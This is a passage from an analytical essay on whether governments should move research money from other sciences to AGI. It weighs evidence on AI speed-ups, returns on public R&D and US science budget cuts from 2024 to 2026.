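That is a tenfold speed-up, but it depends on how much of the project is unavoidable waiting. Eight of the nine tasks count as cognitive, including ethics approval and publication, where researchers spend much of the time waiting. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spent only about six hours on each round. Speeding up peer review a hundredfold would require journals to change how they work.

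| What AI can't shorten | Length of project | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months of biology | 3.6 months | 10 |
| 3 months of biology and 6 months of waiting for committees and reviewers | 9.5 months | 3.8 |
| 12 months of biology | 12.2 months | 2.9 |

*The first row is the example from Hebenstreit and colleagues. The other two change only what counts as unavoidable.*

The team also asked eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led, which had taken six years on average. Seven thought the advanced scenario overestimated the speed-up for running experiments, and seven thought the same about generating hypotheses. More of them found the speed-up plausible for ethics approval and writing papers. All eight considered the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools at least a moderate limit, and six called it a major or crucial one. One pointed out that taking blood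 from 200 people takes a certain amount of time.

Eight people are too few to settle the question, and experts can be wrong about what a new technology will do in their own field. The published speed-ups are also weak evidence for the scenario, because many cover a single task in favourable conditions and some come from companies describing their own products. One automated chemistry system ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times as fast as a person working by hand, but partly because it ran 16 at once. People in a well-equipped laboratory might also have run several at once.

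The US government's Genesis Mission aims to double scientific productivity within ten years, according to *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026).

### More papers without more progress?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025) that AI might slow scientific progress. The number of scientific papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but the available measures suggest that progress has been constant or has slowed. For example, 90% of the papers behind the 1970 Nobel prizes were from the previous 20 years, compared with 50% of those behind the 2015 prizes.

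Narayanan and Kapoor think the flood of papers may be part of why scientific progress has slowed. Scientists can read only so much, so when a field produces more papers, they pay more attention to famous work and less to new ideas. Universities also reward people for publishing often, which encourages safe projects. If AI helps everyone write more papers, both problems get worse. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

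They also expect AI to spread errors. They report that mistakes in using machine learning had affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields, even before scientists began using chatbots. A review of over 400 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 with AI found that none had produced a clinically useful tool. Scientists could also keep believing a bad theory because AI makes good predictions from it. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' movements very accurately by adding more and more corrections to their model.

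This argument is stronger for current AI than for AGI. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that it opens with predictions about future AI but then discusses the language models of 2025. A system that could do nearly all of a scientist's work could also read every new paper, repeat the analysis and point out the errors. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI can help find mistakes, and they describe projects that already use it for this. But human scientists would still have to decide which results to believe and build on, unless they left those decisions to AGI too.

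Some evidence suggests that AI narrows research. Hao and colleagues analysed about 41 million papers in a 2026 *Nature* study, cited in The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system*. They found that scientists who use AI publish roughly three times as many papers as those who don't, but that the range of topics scientists study shrinks by nearly 5% where they adopt AI. One explanation is that AI works best where there is already plenty of data, so researchers move to those subjects. AI may not have caused all of the extra output, because ambitious or well-funded scientists may also be quicker to adopt it. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* describes a similar effect in more than 2,000 college admissions essays, where each additional essay by a person added more new ideas than each additional one by AI. Student essays are only indirect evidence about science, however.

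### What AI has done so far

The most dramatic results have been in mathematics. Jeannot reports that in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 took a few hours to solve a problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had worked on for several weeks. In May, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, using methods from a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply to it.

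In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes proof. Many include formal proofs, which a program called Lean can check for validity, but people still have to check that the formal statement means what its author claims. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs may contain errors. There was no sign in October that a journal had accepted any of the manuscripts, though most journals take much longer to review a paper.

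*A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, by cpwalker, describes a theoretical physics collaboration in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found a pattern in calculations about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had studied those calculations for 40 years. Physicists could check the pattern with more mathematics, without building a particle accelerator.

AI's most famous success in biology is still AlphaFold, which has predicted more than 200 million protein structures. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* quotes Hassabis's claim that this was "a billion years of PhD time done in one year." MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 300 billion hours of work, or about 150 million years at 2,000 hours a year. Both comparisons assume that biologists would otherwise have worked out every structure in the laboratory. They would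 instead have chosen the proteins that mattered most to them, because most of the 200 million would never have been worth the effort.

AlphaFold's training data cost far more than the training itself. The 2021 paper by John Jumper and colleagues on AlphaFold 2, the version that predicted those structures, reports that the final run used 128 processor cores for about 11 days. At an assumed dollar per core per hour, that would cost about $34,000, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. AlphaFold learned from roughly 150,000 structures that biologists had shared in a free archive, and most of the money spent on determining them was public. If each structure cost $100,000, the total was $15 billion, more than 400,000 times the cost of the training run.

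AlphaFold also sped up only part of the work. It predicts a protein's final shape, but to design a drug, researchers often need to know how other molecules attach to the protein, and learning that still takes experiments. Blekhman compares the forecasts of much faster science to earlier predictions that new technology would quickly make workers more productive, which did not come true as the technology's champions expected.

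In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, according to Reuters. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. We therefore can't tell how much AI sped up the discovery unless we know what Claude added and how long the group would have taken without it.

AI has made some early drug research faster. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe a treatment for pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease, that went from discovery to the last stage before human trials in 18 months instead of the usual five or six years. The Goldman Sachs analysis of about 100 AI-developed candidates suggests a different benefit, a success rate of about 10% compared with 6% historically. At that rate, testing the same number of candidates would produce about two-thirds more drugs, but none of them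 would reach patients any sooner. The difference is only about four successes in 100 candidates, so it could partly be luck.

These fields differ mainly in how scientists check whether an idea is right. A mathematician can have a computer check a formal proof, but a chemist has to make the compound, and a doctor has to see what happens to patients.

### Could narrow AI provide most of the gain?

If a program as cheap as AlphaFold can transform part of biology, other sciences might not need AGI. Funders could pay for narrow scientific AI and the data to train it, without relying on a guess about when AGI will arrive.

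The case for narrow AI is strongest in fields where experiments take up much of the time. Suppose half of a field's time goes on experiments that no AI can shorten. If narrow tools make the other half five times as fast, the field advances about 1.7 times as fast. AGI that made that half 100 times as fast would raise the figure only to 2.0, so the narrow tools would provide most of the possible gain. In a field where only 5% of the time goes on such experiments, the same tools would make progress 4.2 times as fast, and AGI would make it 16.8 times as fast. By this calculation, the case for waiting for AGI is stronger in mathematics than in medicine.

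Narrow tools probably couldn't speed up all of the thinking in a field. AlphaFold had a clearly defined question, a way to score the answers and 150,000 examples, and few problems in biology have all three. General-purpose models solved Knuth's problem, which nobody would have built a special program for, and settled the Erdős conjecture. Choosing a question, noticing a surprising result and connecting two distant fields are also hard to turn into separate tools. If a project has ten equally long steps, a tool that did one step instantly would make the project only about 1.1 times as fast, while a system that did nine instantly would make it ten times as fast.

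A general system might also reduce the share of work that is fixed, for example by inventing a reliable substitute for animal tests. Amodei is counting on such discoveries. But narrow tools can reduce that share too, as AlphaFold does by letting researchers skip some laboratory work. Neither kind of AI has yet removed the need for human trials.

Today's language models fall between AlphaFold and AGI. They can help with many kinds of research but cannot yet do nearly all of a scientist's work. A funder could pay for scientists to use these models, and for better data and automated laboratories. Money spent on general models may therefore help science before AGI arrives, although companies are already paying to develop them.

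The two approaches also help at different times. A narrow tool that makes a field 20% faster adds two years' worth of progress during a ten-year wait for AGI. If AGI then sped up the field tenfold, it would make two years' worth of progress in about ten weeks. But a patient who needs a treatment during those ten years can benefit only from the narrow tool.

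## What do other sciences lose when money leaves, and could their work wait?

The break-even calculation assumed that a field losing money keeps 75% or 90% of its pace. Nobody has measured that fraction for a whole science. But economists have measured how much it costs to move scientists from one subject to another, and what research money produces, which gives a rough idea of what a field loses.

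### What does public research return?

The return is hard to measure because the benefits take years to appear and governments often change research budgets when other things are changing too. To address this, *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) classifies every large change in research funding since the Second World War at five American agencies, including NASA, the NIH and the NSF. It picks out the changes that Congress seems to have made for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy, then tracks business productivity (the output companies get from a given amount of labour and equipment) for 15 years after each one.

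More money for non-defence research raised productivity, but the effect became clear only after 8 to 15 years. The main estimate is that adding 1% to the government's stock of research raises productivity by about 0.11%. The stock is worth about 6% of a year's national output. In an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, 1% more research would cost $18 billion and add about $33 billion to annual output, a return of about 180% a year.

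Estimates of the return on non-defence government R&D range from 140% to 210%, depending on the method. Although about 16% of the stock of research goes out of date each year, the return is still far higher than the 12.4% that the Congressional Budget Office estimates for public infrastructure, and well above the 55% that an earlier study found for private R&D. One possible reason for the gap with private R&D is that the government spends 34 cents of each non-defence research dollar on basic research, while companies spend 6 cents.

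To justify diverting public research money, the return on AGI would have to be higher still.

Most of the extra non-defence money went to NASA, much of it for the kind of space program that Weinberg had rated poorly. When Fieldhouse and Mertens left NASA out, their main estimate barely changed but became less certain. This is somewhat encouraging for supporters of a large public AGI program. The results for defence research are less encouraging, because they were too uncertain to show whether it helped or harmed business productivity. Secrecy may be one reason, since companies can't build on results they never see. An AGI program run as secretly as the Manhattan Project would have the same problem.

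The long delay also strengthens the case for moving money to AGI. If AGI arrives in ten years, much of the economic damage from a cut made today would come when AGI could already be repairing it. But these are average returns since World War II, and Fieldhouse and Mertens warn that future returns may differ.

A study of the whole economy can't show which grants produced the gains. Studies of single programs can, but Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that one program may not represent the rest. According to Sampat's *Taking Stock*, biomedicine is probably the easiest field to study because researchers can link public records of grants, papers, patents and drugs.

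Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2018), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used the way the NIH awards grants. Reviewers score the applications, and each NIH institute funds them in order of score until its money runs out. Applications that just make the cutoff are much like those that just miss it. Suppose ten applications in one area of cancer research and ten in one area of heart research fall close to the cutoff, and the NIH happens to fund seven of the cancer applications and three of the heart applications. The cancer area then gets extra money for reasons that have little to do with how promising it is.

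Azoulay and colleagues compared research areas that did and didn't get funding windfalls, and estimated that an extra $10 million in NIH funding leads to 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies. This figure already accounts for companies that cut their own research when the government pays for something similar. Patents are a rough measure, since a few are very valuable and most are worth little.

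Half of the patents were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted, so a cut to cancer research would also slow work on other diseases. The earlier example of closing the NSF left out such losses to fields that kept their own grants, which made diversion look better than it should.

The grants a funder would cut first can still produce research that drug patents cite. In 2025, after the Trump administration proposed cutting the NIH's budget by almost 40%, *Science* published a study by Azoulay, Clancy and two co-authors. They used the NIH's old rankings to find the grants it would not have awarded between 1980 and 2007 if its budget had been 40% smaller. MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* reports that 51.4% of the 557 drugs they studied, all approved between 2000 and 2023, have a patent citing at least one paper from those grants.

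Half the drugs would not necessarily have been lost, because inventors cite papers for many reasons and someone else might have made the same discovery. Only 11.7% of the drugs had patents that drew at least a quarter of their citations from research that a smaller NIH would not have funded.

Direct links are rarer but stronger evidence. In *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, Clancy counts 40 drugs with direct links to any NIH funding, 14 of which have patents that acknowledge support from the lower-ranked grants. That share, 35%, is close to the 40% of grants that the smaller budget would have eliminated. The numbers are small, but they give little reason to think that a funder could take away 40% of the money and lose only the bad ideas.

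### If ideas are getting harder to find

The best economic evidence for wanting AGI is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017). They calculate that American research effort has increased 23-fold since the 1930s, while the growth each unit of effort produces has fallen by a factor of 41. Doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research on crop yields has become about 5% less productive each year, and so has research on cancer and heart disease, measured by deaths prevented.

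When research productivity falls 5% a year, it halves in about 14 years, so a field has to double its research effort every 14 years or so to maintain its pace. Universities can't do this forever by adding scientists, but AI developers might be able to keep doubling the number of AI researchers.

This is a good reason to want AGI, but a poor reason to cut other sciences now. A field that needs more and more effort to keep progressing at the same rate will slow down faster if it loses some of that effort. AGI developers also depend on chips, and chip research is one of the clearest examples of research getting harder.

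Research can become much less productive by Bloom and colleagues' measure and still be a good investment, earning the high returns that Fieldhouse and Mertens found. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed percentage, and say "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title for their paper. A 1% improvement is worth far more in today's economy than it was in the 1930s.

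A newer study, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), disputes the finding itself. It followed American companies' patents over 45 years and found that the average number of patents for a given amount of R&D has risen. The link between a company's patents and its growth has stayed fairly steady, but the growth that patents don't explain has declined.

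In *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, argues that millions of AI researchers might therefore do less for the economy than Amodei hopes. It suggests other causes of slow growth, such as large firms using political influence against competitors and new methods spreading slowly between companies. But a rising number of patents doesn't prove that ideas are as easy to find as before, because companies may be patenting smaller advances. Even if slower growth has other causes, a cancer researcher could still make good use of more help.

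### Why is research hard to move?

Scientists can't change subjects as easily as a government can move their funding. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how biomedical scientists respond when the NIH offers money for a particular topic, such as brain tumours in children. He estimated how much money it takes to persuade a scientist to change topics by looking at whether scientists applied, how large the grants were, and how far each topic was from their earlier work.

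Getting scientists to change what they study takes a lot of money. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) explains that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million in grants in return for changing the content of their research by 30%, more than any of the NIH's common grants provides. Persuading 1,000 scientists to make that change would cost about $4 billion, nearly half the NSF's annual budget. A cell biologist who took up AI would be changing their research by much more than 30%.

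Scientists who won the targeted grants published more, and their work moved closer to what the NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four to five years. The published paper is more positive, and its abstract suggests that the higher productivity of the scientists who pursue these grants may more than offset the extra cost.

The $4 million pays for research rather than going to the scientist personally, so AI companies may be able to attract people for less by offering high salaries. Students and young researchers probably move more easily too. Still, most of the money taken from biology would have to go to people who already work on AI, or to chips for their work, while many biologists would have to find other jobs.

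Research can suffer when funding stops growing, even if it isn't cut. Congress roughly doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, from about $13.6 billion to $27 billion, then growth stopped. Universities had relied on the increase to hire researchers and build laboratories, so applications kept rising. The share of applications the NIH funded fell from about 30% in 2003 to about 20% in 2006.

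A simplified example shows why the change was so abrupt. Suppose a funder supports 400 grants at any time, each lasting four years, and so starts 100 new ones a year. It then doubles its budget in five equal steps, each large enough for 80 more grants:

| Year | Grants ending | Extra grants the budget allows | New grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 100 a year | 80 a year | 180 a year |
| 5 | 180 | 80 | 260 |
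| 6, when growth stops | 180 | none | 180 |

New grants fall by 31% in the sixth year, although the budget hasn't been cut. By then, many of the people who trained during the boom are looking for their first grant.

Competition for NIH money was much weaker when the system was small. An interviewee in Statecraft's *What's Wrong with NIH Grants?* recalls that the agency funded about 60% of applications in the late 1940s and 1950s, and calls today's system "hyper-competitive." A large AGI program could create similar competition for funding in AI research if it grew quickly and then stopped.

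Some losses are permanent. A laboratory that closes may throw away cells from patients who have since died, or strains of mice that took years to breed. A senior technician who retires early takes away unwritten knowledge of how to make an experiment work. In 1964, budget cuts interrupted the measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii, and scientists can't take the missing readings now, even with better instruments. AGI might estimate some lost data from other records, but it couldn't interview people who have died or collect samples from a forest that no longer exists.

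Fieldhouse and Mertens also cite a 2023 study by Babina and colleagues, who found that cuts to federal research grants at universities led to fewer publications and fewer new high-tech companies. Governments can restore the grants later, but by then some of the researchers will have built careers elsewhere.

### What happened when a war took over research?

During the Second World War, the US government concentrated research on a few urgent goals. It paid universities and companies to work on radar, penicillin and the atomic bomb, and many scientists left their own subjects to help. According to Fieldhouse and Mertens, Gross and Sampat (2023) found that these programs led to more long-term innovation and to the post-war growth of technology clusters, where related companies and laboratories gather.

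Other sciences benefited too. The physicist Edward Purcell spent the war working on radar and later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on nuclear magnetic resonance. Weinberg used that discovery to show how unpredictable these benefits are.

The war disrupted scientific training, however. Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research office, estimated in 1945 that about 150,000 more students would have earned bachelor's degrees in science and technology if not for the war. Much of that shortfall came from sending young men to fight, so it is a poor guide to how a peacetime AGI program would affect training.

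The government also paid for its wartime research mostly with new money. When the war ended, many scientists returned to universities that were still open and soon had larger budgets than before. The war is therefore better evidence for a big, well-funded program than for closing other laboratories to pay for one. The benefits of the research are also hard to separate from the war's other effects. Fieldhouse and Mertens think wartime research may explain part of the rapid productivity growth of the 1950s, but manufacturers had also learned a great deal from mass-producing weapons.

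### Could the work simply wait?

If AGI will do science quickly and cheaply, a funder might save money by postponing slow research until it arrives. Albert (2025) makes this argument about charitable projects in *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?* (EA, or effective altruism, is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.) He asks why people spend time and money on problems such as global health if AI will probably solve them. The same reasoning could support a cut to medical research, although Albert wants people to work on AI safety instead and isn't arguing for faster AGI.

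Suppose a research project would take ten years and cost $10 million a year, but AGI could do all of it in one year for $10 million. If the funder waits and AGI arrives in five years, the results come in year six instead of year ten, at a tenth of the total cost.

A third choice is to start now and let AGI finish the project. After five years, half the work is left, and AGI does it in six months. The results come after five and a half years, sooner than if the funder had waited. Postponing the project saves money but not time, unless the early work would lock researchers into a method that AGI couldn't improve.

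The funder also doesn't know when AGI will arrive. As an invented example, suppose there is a 50% chance that it takes five years, a 30% chance that it takes 15, and a 20% chance that it never arrives. If it never arrives, the funder gives up waiting after 20 years and does the project without it.

| AGI arrives | Chance | Results if the funder waits | Results if it starts now | Cost of waiting | Cost of starting now |
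|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 5 years | 50% | year 6 | year 5.5 | $10 million | $55 million |
| In 15 years | 30% | year 16 | year 10 | $10 million | $100 million |
| Never | 20% | year 30 | year 10 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Average | | year 13.8 | year 7.8 | $28 million | $77.5 million |

On average, starting now costs an extra $49.5 million and brings the results about six years sooner, or roughly $8 million per year gained. If the funder were certain that AGI would arrive in five years, starting now would cost an extra $45 million and bring the results only six months sooner, or $90 million per year gained. The choice therefore depends heavily on how sure the funder is about when AGI will arrive.

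If the project would certainly produce a treatment that saves 1,000 lives a year, those figures come to about $8,000 per life with an uncertain date and $90,000 with a certain one. Many health systems would pay either amount. But if the project has only a 1% chance of success, the cost per life rises to about $800,000 and $9 million respectively. A funder confident about AGI could reasonably postpone a project that unlikely to succeed and still pay for the promising treatment.

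The example makes waiting look easier than it is, because it assumes that the funder can find trained staff in 20 years or that AGI won't need any.

### People die while they wait

One reader replied to Albert that even if AGI were certain to eradicate all diseases in five years, many children would die of malaria before then. Donations could save some of them.

This reply is strong when a treatment already exists or is close to approval. It is much weaker for basic research that might lead to a drug in 20 years, because that research won't cure anyone during a five-year wait. Public research takes 8 to 15 years to show up in productivity, which suggests that the reply is weak for a lot of it. The reply is still strong for clinical trials of promising drugs and studies of how to deliver existing ones better.

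Inventing a treatment is also only part of treating people. Very good HIV drugs already exist, but patients still depend on governments to pay for them and clinics to hand them out. A better drug from AGI would need the same clinics, and closing them in the meantime would make it harder to get that drug to patients.

### AGI may come late

Another reader pointed to a 2023 survey of AI experts. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task a human can do by 2047, but for automating every human job, the date was 2116. The questions are so similar that the 69-year gap gives funders reason to be wary of relying on any such date. The experts answered before the rapid progress of the past two years, so both dates may be too late, but newer forecasts could also be wrong.

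A funder could deal with this by dividing the budget, spending one part as if AGI will arrive within ten years and the rest as if it won't arrive this century. Neither part would be ideal for what actually happens, but the funder would avoid basing every laboratory's funding on one forecast.

In a more moderate version of the waiting argument, AGI would reduce the value of today's research, perhaps by 70%, without making it worthless. That would be a good reason to stop projects that were barely worth funding. But if the return on public research were 171%, one of Fieldhouse and Mertens' main estimates, a 70% reduction would still leave about 51%, four times the estimated return on infrastructure. AGI might still be a better use of the money, though a reader of Albert's post doubted that the next dollar spent on it would have any effect.

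The argument for waiting also applies to AI research. If next year's systems will do an AI researcher's job twice as fast, funders have the same reason to postpone this year's work. AI developers can answer that next year's systems depend on today's research. Biologists can give a similar answer, because AGI will need data that someone has to collect.

### Slow experiments should start early

Suppose doctors want to follow healthy people for 15 years to see who develops dementia, then spend five years analysing the results. AGI arrives in ten years and speeds up only the analysis, by a factor of ten.

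If the study starts now, the doctors finish collecting data in year 15 and AGI finishes the analysis six months later. If they wait ten years for AGI before starting, the results arrive ten years later, in year 25.5.

Postponing the analysis by a year would delay its results by only about five weeks, as in the break-even example, while postponing work that AGI can't speed up delays the results by the full year. A funder who expects AGI soon should therefore cut back on analysis before slow data collection.

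Research that uses information scientists already have, such as long calculations, literature reviews and new analyses of public data, can wait most safely. Stopping it completely would still be risky, because students learn to judge research by doing some of it themselves.

Long medical studies, climate records and surveys of disappearing species would lose time or data if they were paused. Trials of treatments that could help people now shouldn't wait either. Other work can pause if someone looks after what it depends on. A laboratory might postpone experiments but keep its frozen cells, its breeding animals and the few people who know how to use them. That would free less money for AGI than closing the laboratory, but the scientists, or AGI, could resume the work later.

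## Is money already moving from other sciences to AI?

In the United States, several sciences have lost public money since 2024 while the government has promised more for AI. The break-even calculation was about moving money to research aimed at AGI, so these cuts would be an example only if the money taken from other sciences paid for work that brings AGI closer.

### Who gained inside the National Science Foundation?

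The research account that includes the NSF's technology directorate stayed at $7,176.5 million between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026. Widder calculated that the technology directorate gained $283 million over that period, while the six discipline directorates lost $860 million. The social sciences lost 40%, biology 27%, geosciences 22% and engineering 17%. Congress had said that no directorate should fall more than 5% below its 2024 level, but all six did, including the one for computing.

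NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* confirms Widder's starting point. The six directorates' spending for fiscal 2024 adds up to $5.38 billion, so a loss of $860 million is 16%, as he says. His figures for 2026 come from NSF's spending plan, but the agency didn't spend all its money that year, so some directorates may have received less than planned.

This money was diverted, but probably little of it went to AI. The technology directorate gained only a third of what the six lost. Widder found that most of the rest went to programs that span several disciplines, to polar research and to the agency's support services. The technology directorate itself isn't an AI program. It began with schemes that help researchers start companies and small firms do research, and by law 41% of its 2025 budget went to small businesses.

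NSF's *Artificial Intelligence* lists $72 million of AI funding for the technology directorate, about 12% of what the directorate spent in fiscal 2024. If AI received the same share of the extra $283 million, it gained about $33 million, or 4% of the $860 million that the six directorates lost. Because the administration has made AI a priority, the true figure could be several times higher and still be a small part of that loss.

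### X-Labs and the withheld grants

Some programs lost much more than 16%. Eos' *NSF Cuts Hundreds of Science Program Budgets by up to 30%* describes a memo of 18 June 2026, which the journal *Science* obtained. The memo told program managers in one unit for mathematics and physical sciences that their budget for the year was 30% below the previous year's $260 million. It also told them to withdraw awards they had already recommended and not to tell the applicants.

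People inside the NSF told *Science* they suspected that the money was going to X-Labs, a $1.5 billion initiative in the agency's technology directorate. Widder points out that X-Labs is not mentioned in the law that set the 2026 budget, and that the NSF has not explained the cuts. In *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say*, Julia Phillips, a former member of the board that oversaw the agency, objected to the change, arguing that new technologies depend on the kind of basic research that was losing money.

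X-Labs will pay independent teams $10 million to $50 million a year each to solve specific scientific problems. The first teams will work on instruments for sensing and imaging and on parts for quantum computers, according to R&D World's *NSF bets $1.5B on X-Labs initiative to fund ‘generational breakthrough‘*. Some may use AI to turn measurements into images, but none is trying to build AGI. The $1.5 billion covers a decade, so if the NSF spends it evenly, X-Labs will cost $150 million a year, less than a fifth of what the six directorates lost.

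The idea behind X-Labs has little to do with AI. *The Institute for Progress and Science Funding* links it to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants the government to give flexible, multi-year budgets to research teams outside universities. The think tank has worked with the NSF since 2023 to test new ways of awarding money.

*Nature* reported a different destination for the money in a July story headlined *NSF plans cuts to core science programmes to fund White House initiative* (Garisto, 2026). According to AIP's *THE WEEK OF OCT 5, 2026* (2026), *Nature* found that the NSF was holding back about $1 billion for the Grand Research Challenges, an initiative of the White House science office.

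By the end of fiscal 2026, the NSF had committed $6.4 billion to research, 23% less than the year before. AIP reports that it made 6,218 awards, down from 8,647 in 2025 and 10,937 in 2024. On 2 October, the New York Times reported that the agency had withheld $1.4 billion, about one-fifth of its main research budget (quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds*, 2026). The official schedule in OpenOMB's *Research and Related Activities* lists an estimated $1.7 billion in leftover research money at the start of fiscal 2027.

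The NSF has two years to spend this money, so it could still fund the sciences Congress had in mind. A spokesperson said the agency had carried the money over for priorities that match the administration's. Two unnamed sources told the New York Times that those priorities include AI and quantum computing, according to UA.News' *Lofgren questions NSF over $1.4 billion for research*. If the sources are right, some of the money will move from other sciences to AI. Nobody has said how much, or that any of it is for AGI.

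In medicine, by contrast, the National Institutes of Health spent its whole budget of around $34 billion for outside research, according to a report cited by AIP. Noam Ross, whose project Grant Witness tracks federal grants, attributes the difference between the agencies to the restrictions that Congress wrote into their budgets. Medical research would have been a far larger source of money for a coordinated plan to pay for AI out of other sciences.

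### A budget that Congress has not passed

In April 2026, the White House asked Congress to cut the NSF from $8.75 billion to about $4 billion in fiscal 2027. *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the agency would award 2,100 research grants, down from 5,800 in 2025. The engineering directorate would lose 75% of its money, biology 72%, computing 63% and technology 43%.

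The FY27 budget request would also cut AI research, which a government would be unlikely to do if it wanted to move money from other sciences to AGI. The request would reduce the NSF's AI funding by 32%, from $965 million in 2025 to $655 million, according to Finkelstein's *FY27 Science Budget*.

That cut is weaker evidence against diversion than it first appears, because the rest of the agency would shrink faster, raising AI's share of the NSF's budget from about 11% to 16%. NSF's budget tables from a year earlier list AI totals of $636 million and $655 million, so 2025 may have been an unusually good year, and the request would return AI roughly to its previous level. The White House is protecting AI research better than biology, but it isn't giving the NSF more money for AI.

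The bigger increases are elsewhere in the budget:

| Agency or activity | Proposed change for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | about −$5.6 billion (12%) |
| National Science Foundation | −$4.75 billion (54%) |
| NASA science | about −$3.3 billion (46%) |
| Department of Energy, Office of Science | about −$1.3 billion (15%) |
| AI across the Department of Energy | +$1.2 billion |
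| Defence | +$445 billion (42%) |

*Based on figures from Finkelstein and Zhang. The amounts marked "about" follow from the percentages.*

The four science budgets would lose a total of about $15 billion, and the extra AI money at the Department of Energy equals only 8% of that. But the extra money nearly matches the cut to the department's Office of Science, which pays for much of the country's physics. Finkelstein says this cut would fund a new AI and quantum office and seven AI supercomputers. This is the budget's clearest proposal to take money from another science for AI. The supercomputers would go to Argonne and Oak Ridge, two national laboratories where scientists would use them for research.

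None of these proposals is law, and Congress rejected a similar request for fiscal 2026. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reported in November that Senate appropriators wanted modest increases for the NSF and NASA science in 2027, while House appropriators backed cuts of 20% to the NSF and 17% to NASA science. Temporary funding expires on 11 December. The Planetary Society's *The Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026* (2026) predicts that the final decision will probably fall to the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

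Even if Congress rejects the cuts again, officials can withhold money or move it within an agency, as the NSF did in 2026. Zoe Lofgren, who is likely to chair the House science committee, wants laws that give agencies less freedom to do this, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*.

### Five billion dollars for AI in science

The most direct announcement that money would move to AI came on 22 July 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee that the government would spend $5 billion on AI for science and take the money from the NSF, NASA and other agencies. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported that the money would pay for research awards, scientific datasets and facilities. Kratsios also said that total federal research funding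 would fall in 2027, so the AI spending will leave less for other research.

The pledge helps to define the Genesis Mission, which President Trump announced in November 2025 without a budget. In March 2026, the Department of Energy, which runs the mission, offered $293 million to teams that apply AI to more than 20 problems in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and manufacturing. Awards range from $500,000 to $750,000 in the first phase and from $6 million to $15 million in the second (Liu, 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*).

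This spending is on AI for science, not research aimed at AGI, and the fields whose budgets fund it may not lose much. Suppose a chemist who used to receive a grant to test new battery materials now receives one to test the same materials with AI. The government would record this as money moving from chemistry to AI, though the chemist would still be working on the same problem. A botanist who collects rare plants has less use for AI and would be more likely to lose the grant altogether.

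Some of the $5 billion could help AGI developers indirectly, if laboratories buy their products or publish data useful for training general systems. But even if agencies spent it all in one year and every dollar reached a developer, it would be less than 1% of what the four largest technology companies plan to invest.

Asad Ramzanali, who worked in the White House science office under President Biden, welcomed the $293 million but worried that it came with a proposed 55% cut to the NSF. He told Liu that future advances in AI may come from biologists, mathematicians and cognitive scientists, so the government should fund both. An NSF representative replied that the two agencies' work is complementary and that their leaders coordinate it, but coordination won't replace the funding that research programs lose.

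### What reasons does the administration give?

Officials have given many reasons for these changes, but AGI is not prominent among them. A September 2025 memo from the White House budget and science offices described earlier research spending as "unfocused" and "weighed down by woke ideology." As Finkelstein summarises it, the memo set five priorities: emerging technologies (such as AI), energy, security, health and biotechnology, and space.

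Budget requests also favour AI. The NSF request for 2026 singled out AI, quantum science and the technology directorate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. Michigan Public (2025) quotes the White House's plan to keep AI funding level while cutting climate research, clean energy, "woke" social science and "low priority areas of science." Officials valued AI above these fields but did not claim that it would soon do their work.

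Politics explains the cuts to social science better than AI does. A White House spokesman said the administration wanted to lead in advanced technology, "not in ideologically driven social sciences" (Riddle, 2026, *The potential consequences of cutting funds for behavioral science*). By 28 May 2026, the NSF had made only seven awards in the social and behavioural sciences, although it usually makes hundreds a year. According to *National Science Foundation Sued Over Plan To Defund Unit* (Muyskens, 2026), researchers sued in November to stop the agency from closing its directorate for these fields, which funds 64% of American social science research.

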